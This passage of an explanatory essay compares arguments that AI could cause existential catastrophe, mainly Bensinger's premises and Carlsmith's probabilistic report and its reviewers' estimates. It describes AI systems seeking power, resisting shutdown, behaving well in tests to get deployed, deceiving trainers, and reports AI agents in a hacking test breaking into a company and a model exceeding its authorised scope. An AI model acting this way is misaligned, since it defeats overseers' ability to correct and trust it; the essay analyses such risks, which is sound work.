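Bensinger admits that premise 5 is "obviously a lot stronger than the conclusion requires", since a breakthrough might happen and still not be enough to avert catastrophe. He used the strong version because he thought it was true, and because disaster looks more overdetermined if even the stronger claim is justified.

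Rejecting premise 5 may therefore do little to help a critic's case. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of some breakthrough, but that only one breakthrough in four would be enough to prevent disaster. She gives a 60% chance to there being no breakthroughs, so she should deny that this is very likely, as premise 5 claims. But she gives 90% to the weaker claim that there will be no sufficient breakthrough. If she also gives 90% to each of the three defaults on that weaker assumption, she ends up at the same 66% as before. To get far below that, she has to argue both that breakthroughs will happen and that they will be sufficient.

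Replacing premise 5 with the weaker claim would also require changing premises 1 to 3, since they describe what happens without breakthroughs of any kind. If a sufficient breakthrough is just whatever prevents ruin, the changed premises come close to the claim that ruin will happen unless something prevents it, which is a problem that also arose in the dispute over Chalmers's "absent defeaters". The weaker version therefore needs an independent account of which breakthroughs would be sufficient.

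Bensinger also sounds less confident about premise 5 than its wording, "very likely", implies. He writes that he "weakly" predicts there will be no breakthroughs in either field.

Some of Bensinger's reasons for pessimism are hard to find in the list. He says that MIRI's expectation of sudden, rapid gains in AI capabilities may be the main reason it is more pessimistic than others about how governments will respond. Yudkowsky listed rapid gains as a separate item in his 2016 list for Caplan, but Bensinger mentions them only in his supporting material. The five premises also don't include a date for AGI, though the date is a crux for him. In his prose case from April, he wrote that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away.

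### What readers objected to

Several readers of Bensinger's post gave the number or letter of the claim they rejected. One wrote that 1b didn't hold, because an AI system could have preferences and act on them competently without having a coherent goal to maximise. Another rejected 3a because extra thinking speeds up technology less and less, since progress also requires experiments.

The most common complaint was about the term "STEM-level AGI". One reader asked whether it meant the level of all humanity or of one human, and in that case which one. The same reader said that people seem to be STEM-level and asked why they can't already perform pivotal acts. Another objected that STEM is a field, not a level.

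Bensinger suggested the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates as a possible standard. He also suggested testing whether a system would eventually build a superintelligence given enough time, data and infrastructure. He thought that top human scientists would pass this test and that a million chimpanzees would fail it even with billions of years. In his view, the weakest STEM-level AGIs couldn't perform a pivotal act, but much more powerful systems would follow within a few years.

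The vagueness matters because the term appears in every premise, and moving the threshold makes some premises easier to accept and others harder. With a high threshold, premise 3 is easier to believe, since the first systems to qualify would already be formidable. But those systems would probably arrive later, giving researchers more time for the breakthroughs that premise 5 rules out. A low threshold has the opposite effects. A reader who unknowingly uses a high threshold for premise 3 and a low one for premise 5 will find the argument more convincing than it is.

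One reader called premise 3 "a weird amalgamation" of two levels of capability: understanding the situation and being able to kill everyone. The reader thought the second was much harder to reach, since making things work in the physical world takes a lot of trial and error. Someone else replied that humans took over much of the planet within millennia, without waiting for evolution to adapt their bodies, and that computers run far faster than brains.

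The two levels should have separate numbers, whoever is right about the speed. If AI systems understand their situation years before they can kill everyone, developers may have time to catch and correct a system with dangerous aims, but the system may also have time to learn to hide those aims. The argument would go differently in these two cases, which premise 3 does not distinguish.

The same reader objected to premise 1, arguing that a misaligned AGI would by default be indifferent to human survival rather than want to kill people. If it depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips, killing them would be self-defeating, so it would want to do so only if it was confident that it could replace everything they do to keep it running.

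Bensinger has a partial answer in 1b, where the system kills people only if there is a "sufficiently cheap" way to do it. That condition isn't met if the system would be much worse off without its human workforce. But then premise 3 would have to be stronger, because early systems would need to be able to manage without people as well as kill them.

Another reader had GPT-4 simplify the argument for schoolchildren and thought the result "pretty good". The simplified version says that an AI that doesn't value human survival "might want to harm us" and that early AI "might be powerful enough" to do it, whereas Bensinger had written "as a strong default" in both claims. It still concludes that AI would likely harm people, so its premise 4 has to justify the step from "might" to "likely", which is much harder to defend.

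### The same case as a book

Yudkowsky and MIRI president Soares made their case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They wrote it for a general audience, with many parables and analogies. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book is inherently difficult to answer because it does not "cleanly lay out" its premises. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, so they have a financial interest in the question. They also said there was "no standard argument to respond to" and that the book came closer than anything else to a canonical case. Bensinger's five premises had been public for more than two years by then, but he had never claimed they were canonical.

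The critics had to state the book's thesis themselves before they could criticise it. They read it as claiming that AI systems trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by someone who agreed with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares had to say, reconstructed the case differently. It lists three explicit premises:

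- A superintelligent AI would be capable of destroying humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
- All existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed.

The reviewer also found two implicit premises, which the book barely argues for. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs before acting.

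The reviewer thought the first explicit premise was the strongest and was still uncertain about the second after reading the book. The reviewer also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares "don't really prove their case" on whether it is safe to wait. According to the review, most of the intelligent disagreement is about the implicit premise that superintelligence must come with long-term goals. The reviewer found it exasperating to read the book and have to "reconstruct half its argument".

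Bensinger's list makes part of that work unnecessary, because the premise about goals is close to his premise 1a. The premise about waiting has no equivalent in his list, because his argument ends with a prediction rather than the book's demand for a worldwide ban. Someone could accept all five of his premises and still need a further argument about what to do and when.

The book's defenders gave different answers. S.K., who reposted the Mechanize essay on the forum LessWrong with comments between its paragraphs, said the book's arguments were easy to condense and summarized them chapter by chapter. S.K.'s summary included the claims that intelligence is the source of humanity's power and that an AI's goals correlate at best with whatever its training reinforced, which may differ from what its developers intended. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an "unfortunate quirk" that hurts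 the arguments' reception but not their relevance to reality.

S.K. is right that a determined reader can find a line of argument in the book, but chapter summaries don't show which claims the conclusion depends on or how confident a reader has to be in each. Barnett and colleagues, the reviewer and S.K. produced three different outlines, so a critic who answers one can expect to be told that the real argument is a different one.

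In the comments on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called the point about alien preferences a red herring, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous, and wanted critics to answer the best version of the case. Another replied that alien preferences were a crux for Yudkowsky and Soares, and that an argument without them would be a different argument. The two had to settle what the book's argument was before they could debate whether it was sound. Bensinger's premise 2 is only that AGIs won't value human survival as an end, so it doesn't require their preferences to be alien.

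His numbering also helps locate Barnett and colleagues' disagreement. They argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI deployed them, found problems and fixed them, without discovering any key solution to alignment. They expect a long middle stage in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, and they think developers can keep correcting problems during it. They could therefore accept premise 5, that no breakthroughs are coming, and deny that safety requires one. They would probably reject 1c and 2c instead.

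Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fixes for weak systems will have to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. The two sides therefore disagree about whether safety methods that work on weak systems will also work on strong ones, and numbered premises would have helped them find that specific disagreement sooner.

But Barnett and colleagues mainly complained that the book's theory made no testable predictions about current AI systems. One reader on the forum replied that logical arguments are still valid when the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Bensinger's numbered premises are easier to cite than the book's, but they don't settle this dispute. They too describe systems that did not exist when he wrote them, and he lists no observation of current systems that would show one of them to be false.

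## How does Carlsmith's argument turn six premises into a probability?

Bensinger said he could recast his argument in terms of probabilities if a conversation called for it. Joseph Carlsmith had already made a probabilistic case in April 2021, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has six premises, each with a credence. Multiplying the credences gives a probability of about 5% that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were right. He cared less about the number than about laying out the arguments so that people could debate them productively.

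### The systems the argument is about

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on the term "AGI". It is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done very well, give significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy.
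- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as an agentic planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. It lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it stopped people from switching it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans.

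Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. It does not have to maximise a utility function or work in any particular way inside. The commenter's objection to Yudkowsky, that real AIs would not have utility functions, therefore does not apply here.

Carlsmith deliberately sets a low bar for advanced capability, and he warns that some APS systems might not be very threatening even in large numbers. As with Bensinger's "STEM-level AGI", a low bar makes the first premise easier to believe and the later ones harder.

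### The six premises

Each credence after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so Carlsmith can multiply the credences by the chain rule. The last column gives the probability that every premise up to that point holds.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
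| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet if deployed than to build ones that would, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways (say, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars). | 65% | 13.5% |
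| 5. Taken together, some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In premises 3 and 4, the power-seeking has to come from problems with the systems' objectives.

**Premise 1** rests mainly on Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on expert opinion and on investigations at Open Philanthropy. In one of these, his colleague Ajeya Cotra's model produced a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. Carlsmith also cites a survey in which experts' answers depended heavily on the question. Their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the framing. For the full automation of labour by the same year, it was 3% or 10%. He gives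 the exact figures little weight and encourages readers to substitute their own forecasts.

For **premise 2**, Carlsmith argues mainly that planning and strategic awareness are useful, since people want to automate jobs, like running a company, that seem to need both. He also sees an incentive to build systems that plan if they are the cheapest capable systems to build. By analogy, if people will buy tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables. His 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that narrow systems could do most tasks. He notes that people have often wrongly predicted that AI would need a certain ability for a task because humans use it.

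**Premise 3** is about power-seeking, which is narrower than misalignment. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it cut off one of them during storms. The system is misaligned, but it becomes much more dangerous only if it also resists being taken off the grid, or hacks into other computers to plan its electricity deliveries better. Carlsmith expects a strategically aware planner with flawed objectives to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and he doesn't assign it a separate probability.

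Carlsmith thinks developers may struggle to prevent it because they usually select systems for their behavior and don't directly control the systems' goals. Suppose developers train a system to leave mazes, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system might learn to look for green arrows, and nobody would notice until it was put in a maze where the arrow was somewhere else. A strategically aware system might also behave well in tests just to get deployed.

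Carlsmith still gives premise 3 only 40%, because it sets a fairly low standard for safety. A system has to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every physically possible one, which he expects would be very difficult to achieve. Developers can also limit the system's abilities and opportunities as well as shape its objectives. Moreover, the premise is a comparison, so even if safe systems are hard to build, the premise is false if unsafe ones are nearly as hard to make attractive, perhaps because tests expose their faults.

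For **premise 4**, he considers the objection that people don't use technology they can't make safe, just as they would stop flying if engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing. He replies by imagining laboratory chimpanzees, engineered to be cleverer than people, that will design vaccines or military strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, people would be under great pressure to use the chimps, and anyone who refused might lose out to a rival who didn't. He expects that some of the many developers would take the risk. His 35% doubt comes partly from expecting "warning shots", smaller failures in weaker systems that could prompt people to act in time. The premise's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

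**Premise 5** requires a far larger disaster than that. Before it happened, governments might ban some systems, companies might recall products, and other AI systems might help contain the failing ones. Carlsmith notes that accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But he also points out that climate change is still getting worse, decades after scientists broadly agreed about it. More capable systems may also be better at hiding their behaviour, so fewer warning shots would not prove that developers had fixed the problem.

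Carlsmith says he hasn't thought much about **premise 6**. It would be false if the AI systems went on to create a good future, but he doubts that intelligence alone would lead them to do so. He does not assume that humans should always keep power. He thinks sharing it with AI systems might be right, but that people should choose this deliberately.

### What the 5% covers

The full calculation is:

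0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is the probability that all six premises are true. The probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI is higher, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith suggests that a dangerous system might escape from a laboratory even though nobody wanted to deploy it, which could make premise 3 false. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives described in premise 2. Systems that don't meet the APS definition might seek power too. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases.

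That still leaves out catastrophes in which AI doesn't seek power, such as those where it empowers the wrong people. It also leaves out anything after 2070, so a reader who expects disaster in 2090 could agree with the 5% estimate.

Carlsmith's probabilities reflect some doubts that don't belong to any one premise. He had a general sense that detailed visions of the future turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed AI risk with already worried about it. He tried "hazily" to allow for both. A critic who examines his reasons for each premise therefore won't find everything that influenced his credence in it.

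Carlsmith's central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used high-end estimates for the premises, he got about 40%.

Some premises affect the total much more than others. If Carlsmith became certain of premise 6 and changed nothing else, the total would rise only to 5.4%. Certainty about premise 1 would raise it to 7.9%, and certainty about either premise 3 or premise 5 would raise it to 12.8%.

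In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave neither a reason nor new credences for the premises, and several different changes could have produced the rise. Adding ten percentage points to each of premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 gives 10.7%, which would mean he had become a little more pessimistic about most of the premises. Doubling only premise 3, to 80%, gives 10.3%, which would mean he had changed his mind about how hard it is to build safe systems. The six premises were meant to make such differences visible, but a reader who sees only the new total can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

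### Fewer premises, and the same premises turned around

Carlsmith knew of the charge that splitting an outcome into many stages lowers the estimate. Partly in response, he added an appendix with other versions of the argument. The shortest has three premises:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. (65%)
2. It will be much more difficult to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy. (35%)
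3. Deployed systems that seek power in this way will disempower humans on a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe. (20%)

Carlsmith sets the second credence at 35% instead of 40% because the incentives premise has been dropped, and he reasons that a flawed system is less likely to look attractive without strong incentives. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%.

Strictly speaking, the short version's probability should not be lower than the original 5.1%, because the short version covers every scenario in which all six premises hold, as well as scenarios without strong incentives. The gap is small enough to be due to rounding, and Carlsmith regarded differences of about this size as noise. But the agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that 5% is right, since Carlsmith wrote both and admits that he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

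The short version also hides some disagreements. Suppose two people both give its third premise 20%. One thinks a trillion-dollar failure is 90% likely but would have only a 22% chance of growing into a catastrophe. The other thinks such a failure is 25% likely but would have an 80% chance of becoming a catastrophe. Their answers match, even though they should prepare for very different futures. Carlsmith warns that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

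He also restated the three-premise and six-premise versions in positive terms, as ways for things to go well. In the shorter one, there is a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible. If they are, there is a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build. If they are much harder, there is still an 80% chance that the unsafe ones won't cause a catastrophe. Any one of these is enough, as with the survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, so the probability of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is:

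0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 0.95

People may give inconsistent probabilities depending on whether the premises describe things going wrong or going right, even though the arithmetic is equivalent. Someone reluctant to write down any number above 80% will tend to understate the danger in the first case and overstate it in the second.

Carlsmith later condensed the report for an essay collection from Oxford University Press, as *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*.

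### Hadshar's four steps

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a simpler version of the argument to organise the evidence, and gives no probabilities:

1. In the not-too-distant future, some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk.
2. Some capable AI systems will develop goals that are misaligned with human goals.
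3. Some capable, misaligned systems will seek power in order to achieve their goals.
4. This will lead to human disempowerment, which will be an existential catastrophe.

Hadshar divides some of these steps further. For example, she splits the first into claims about when the systems will arrive, how capable they will be, whether they will pursue goals consistently, and whether they will know they are AI systems.

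Hadshar matches her claims to Carlsmith's premises in an appendix, but his premise about incentives has no counterpart. She also omits his trillion-dollar threshold and 2070 date. Her second and third steps could be true of a single system that never leaves a laboratory, so they are easier to accept than Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4. Her fourth step therefore has to cover more. One reader may think that companies would refuse to deploy a dangerous system, and another that they would deploy it but people would stop it in time. These readers can reject different premises on Carlsmith's list, but both have to reject the fourth step on Hadshar's.

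Her version has the advantage of giving power-seeking its own step. A critic who accepts that AI systems will have the wrong goals, but doubts that they will seek power, can reject her third step. Carlsmith's premise 3 combines the question of power-seeking with questions about how hard it is to build safe systems and how attractive unsafe ones will look.

Simple claims of this kind are also easier to check against evidence. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, but not that they would do so severely enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The evidence that systems learn the wrong goal from good training was more speculative. In one experiment, an agent trained on mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner rather than to the cheese. But researchers could observe only its behavior, so they couldn't be sure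 that it had a goal at all.

For power-seeking, she found strong conceptual arguments and some formal proofs, although Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much such proofs establish. She found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Her overall verdict, "concerning but inconclusive", may lean towards concern because she based it partly on interviews with six researchers who all worked on existential risk from AI.

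### What the events of 2026 change

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This supports Carlsmith's premise 1, although completing long tasks half the time is not the same as outperforming the best humans. Making premise 1 more likely should not by itself raise the later credences, because they already assume that premise 1 is true. But they could rise if APS systems arrive early. When Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40%, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on safety, and APS systems built in the next few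 years would leave much less time.

Two other facts bear on premises 3 and 4 and point in different directions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Carlsmith lists hacking and illicit coordination between AI systems as examples of power-seeking, so this supports his view that such behaviour is hard to prevent. It may also be the real-world case that Hadshar couldn't find in 2023. But the damage was far below the trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra,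 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That is some evidence that developers won't deploy systems with visible faults, though Carlsmith worried about the least cautious of many developers. Neither event provides much evidence about premise 5, which denies that people could contain a far larger failure, or any about premise 6.

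## Where did Carlsmith's reviewers disagree?

Open Philanthropy asked people to review a draft of Carlsmith's report and give their own probability for each premise. Twelve let Open Philanthropy publish their answers, ten under their own names. Their overall probabilities of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 range from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%.

### The reviews and their numbers

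Reviewers filled in a form called *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which goes through the report section by section. Open Philanthropy asked whether they found the reasoning persuasive and what probability they gave each premise. It wanted only a "loose sense" of their views, but preferred even rough probabilities to words like "plausible". Carlsmith then replied in the text of the reviews.

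The ten named reviewers were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. They are not a representative sample, since Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask and several already worked on AI risk. Carlsmith's public spreadsheet gives these figures, with each premise after the first conditional on the earlier ones:

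| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | left out | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
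| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

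The draft included Carlsmith's figures, which may have influenced the reviewers. Four of the nine named reviewers who answered premise 2 gave exactly his 80%. Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4. A matching figure could mean that a reviewer had considered the premise and agreed, or just that they had no strong view.

### Measuring a disagreement with logarithms

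Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to about 0.4%, so Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times as large. Dividing Kokotajlo's figure for each premise by Garfinkel's shows how much each premise contributes to that difference. The ratio for alignment difficulty is 5 (75% divided by 15%), and all six ratios multiply to 108.

A simpler test would be to replace Garfinkel's figures with Kokotajlo's one at a time and see how many percentage points each replacement adds to the total, but the result depends on the order. Adopting Kokotajlo's figure for alignment difficulty would raise Garfinkel's total from 0.4% to 2% if he did it first, and from about 9% to 44% if he did it last, after the other five.

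Logarithms solve this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61 and that of 108 is about 4.68. Alignment difficulty therefore accounts for 1.61/4.68, or 34%, of the gap, whatever the order. Here is the same calculation for all six premises, and for Carlsmith and Thorstad:

| Premise | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Share of gap | Carlsmith ÷ Thorstad | Share of gap |
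|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 2.6 | 20% | 0.87 | −1% |
| 2. Incentives | 1.1 | 3% | 4 | 11% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 5 | 34% | 400 | 48% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 1.8 | 13% | 2.2 | 6% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 3.2 | 25% | 80 | 35% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 1.3 | 6% | 0.97 | 0% |
| All six | 108 | 100% | about 233,000 | 100% |

(The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

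Kokotajlo and Garfinkel disagree a little about nearly every premise, and no single one is a crux. If Garfinkel accepted Kokotajlo's figures for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the two largest sources of the gap between them, his overall estimate would still be only about 6%.

Thorstad's disagreement with Carlsmith is much more concentrated, with 84% of it coming from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. He gives timelines and catastrophe slightly higher probabilities than Carlsmith, which narrows the gap a little. If he accepted Carlsmith's figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment and kept his own for the other four premises, his overall probability would rise from about one in 4.5 million to 0.7%.

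This method weights differences between very small probabilities heavily. If Thorstad had written 1% for alignment difficulty instead of 0.1%, that change alone would have closed 19% of the gap, though his total would still have been only 0.0002%. Differences near 100% get little weight. Garfinkel thinks there is a 25% chance that disempowerment would not be a catastrophe, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance is 2%. This large disagreement about what such a future would be like accounts for only 6% of their gap.

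### When the same total hides opposite views

Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both gave an overall probability of 2%. Wallace put the chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 at only 10%, but the chance of high-impact failures, if the first three premises hold, at 95%. The engineer, by contrast, gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises.

They explain why in their written objections. Wallace suspects that people won't learn how to build APS systems at all without learning a good deal about AI goals and motivations. The engineer expects warning shots and feedback from smaller failures to prevent large ones.

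Suppose Wallace and the engineer both became certain of premise 1, that APS systems will become feasible, and changed nothing else. The engineer's probability that AI systems permanently disempower humanity would rise to only about 2.5%, while Wallace's would be 17%. The 2026 evidence that AI systems can complete longer tasks should therefore matter far more to Wallace than to the engineer.

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also reached similar estimates, 0.5% and 0.4%. Both expect APS systems later than Carlsmith does, but their other disagreements with him differ. Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty but doubts that the resulting failures would disempower humanity. Garfinkel mainly doubts Carlsmith's view of alignment difficulty.

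### Garfinkel on alignment difficulty

Garfinkel named premise 3 as the most important point of disagreement. On a log scale, it accounts for 39% of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's, more than any other premise.

He accepts instrumental convergence as a claim about most possible objectives, but doubts that developers would end up with a system that seeks power in harmful ways. To show how a system could be misaligned without seeking power, he imagines one whose trainers penalise all violence and also penalise walking through the only door marked "FIRE EXIT" in the training environment. The system learns to avoid violence in general, but the only fire exit it learns to avoid is that one. In a new building it may walk through fire exits, but it still won't hurt anyone.

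In another of his examples, a toy car can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning the engine on gives the car far more options, so almost any objective would favour doing so. But if people penalise the car for turning on its engine, it will easily learn not to. Giving it even more options once the engine is on would not make this harder to teach.

He also thinks that some failures are more natural than others. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but trousers made in any sensible way don't explode. He considers it an open question whether a useful AI system that kills everyone is more like a plane that crashes or trousers that explode.

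Carlsmith replied that he worried more about trainers rewarding good behaviour than visibly bad behaviour, because a system might behave well only so that it could gain power later. Training would then reinforce the scheming along with the behaviour. He admitted this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew such deception would never happen.

The written exchange therefore located the disagreement more precisely than the figures of 15% and 40% could. Garfinkel and Carlsmith could now discuss two questions that are not stated in premise 3: whether training tends to produce objectives that give a system a reason to deceive its trainers, and whether the trainers would notice.

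Thorstad gives the same premise 0.1%. According to Carlsmith's spreadsheet, he wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and more clarity about agentic planning. But finding an argument unconvincing isn't enough to justify such a low figure, since the premise could be true for other reasons, so he must also have thought it very unlikely before he considered the argument. In a later paper, Thorstad raises five challenges to power-seeking theorems and applies them to two models, one of which Soares helped to create. Thorstad and Soares, the reviewers with the lowest and highest overall figures, therefore disagree directly about part of the formal case for instrumental convergence.

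### Aschenbrenner on keeping AI systems in check

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) wrote that his two main disagreements were about correction and catastrophe. He expected a misaligned system to appear in a world full of other powerful AI systems, companies and governments, which would restrain it much as they restrain one another. If it began to cause havoc, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips. He thought disaster would require either a sudden leap in one system's abilities or many systems deceiving people in similar ways for years.

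Carlsmith replied that humanity could lose power even if no single AI system took over the world. Chimpanzees have little power compared with people, even though people constantly compete and no single person rules the world. Similarly, AI systems could keep one another in check and still leave humans unable to compete with any of them.

He then described two ways people might remain competitive. They might learn to build safe APS systems as capable as the dangerous ones, or they might fail to do this but have other advantages, such as better cyber defences and control over computer chips. Carlsmith thought those advantages would probably be only a temporary fix, if they worked at all. In his view, the main disagreement was about how much they would help.

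This explains why Aschenbrenner gives disempowerment 20% while Carlsmith gives it 40%. Garfinkel gives it 30%, but found Carlsmith's discussion reasonably persuasive. His main concern was that he didn't know what would count as disempowerment. He asked whether humanity would be disempowered in the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* if AI systems replaced its emulated human minds. Carlsmith replied that it would depend partly on whether people had chosen that outcome.

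The doubts about premise 6 are largely moral, so better forecasts of AI progress would not settle them. Aschenbrenner gives it 50% because he thinks uncorrected AI systems would probably have values that are only subtly wrong and might even be better than human ones. Tarsney gives it 80% and thinks people might have been wrong not to give the systems power in the first place. Garfinkel gives it 75% and points out that humans who stayed in charge might enslave AI systems or create ones that suffer.

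### Answers that didn't fit the form

Kokotajlo's overall figure is 65%, about one and a half times the 44% his premises imply. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said he was more pessimistic than the product of his premises for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel wrote there that his 0.4% had surprised him, because he would have predicted closer to "a couple percent". If 65% and 2% are closer to what they believed, their views differ by a factor of about 33 instead of 108, and multiplying the six premises exaggerated their disagreement.

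In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument. These multiply to 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith gave only 20% to the last premise, that deployed power-seeking systems will cause an existential catastrophe, and this difference accounts for 55% of the gap.

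Merging premises hides very little information here, though it usually hides more. If Soares is 95% confident that high-impact failures will happen, will disempower humanity and will be catastrophic, he must give each of these steps at least 95%, assuming the earlier ones. One of his reasons is that he doesn't expect trillion-dollar failures that people survive. He thinks few systems would be able to cause such a failure but unable to disempower humanity. He expects people would keep deploying risky systems even if there were warning shots.

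Soares also said that he was using his own concept of dangerous AI systems, not Carlsmith's definition of APS systems, and that this might explain some of the apparent disagreement. He thinks strategic awareness doesn't matter much to whether people can build safe AI. His 85% and Carlsmith's 65% for timelines may therefore be answers to slightly different questions.

Carlsmith and Garfinkel had a similar problem with the word "planning". Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it chooses actions using something like a simulation of what would happen. Garfinkel also requires that the system can improve its decisions by thinking for longer, without learning from new experience. AlphaGo can do this by searching through possible moves. Without the search, a single pass through its neural network would still produce a move, but more time would not improve it. After a long exchange, Garfinkel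 said the two still didn't understand each other's views on planning. Because planning is part of the definition of an APS system, this confusion could affect every premise.

Carlsmith and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how soon APS systems would arrive, but this didn't show up in their estimates for premise 1, which has a 2070 deadline. They gave it similar probabilities, 65% and 77%. When they discussed AI progress in the comments, Carlsmith gave about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, and Kokotajlo gave about 50%. Kokotajlo thought this difference didn't matter much for decisions, but Carlsmith thought it might.

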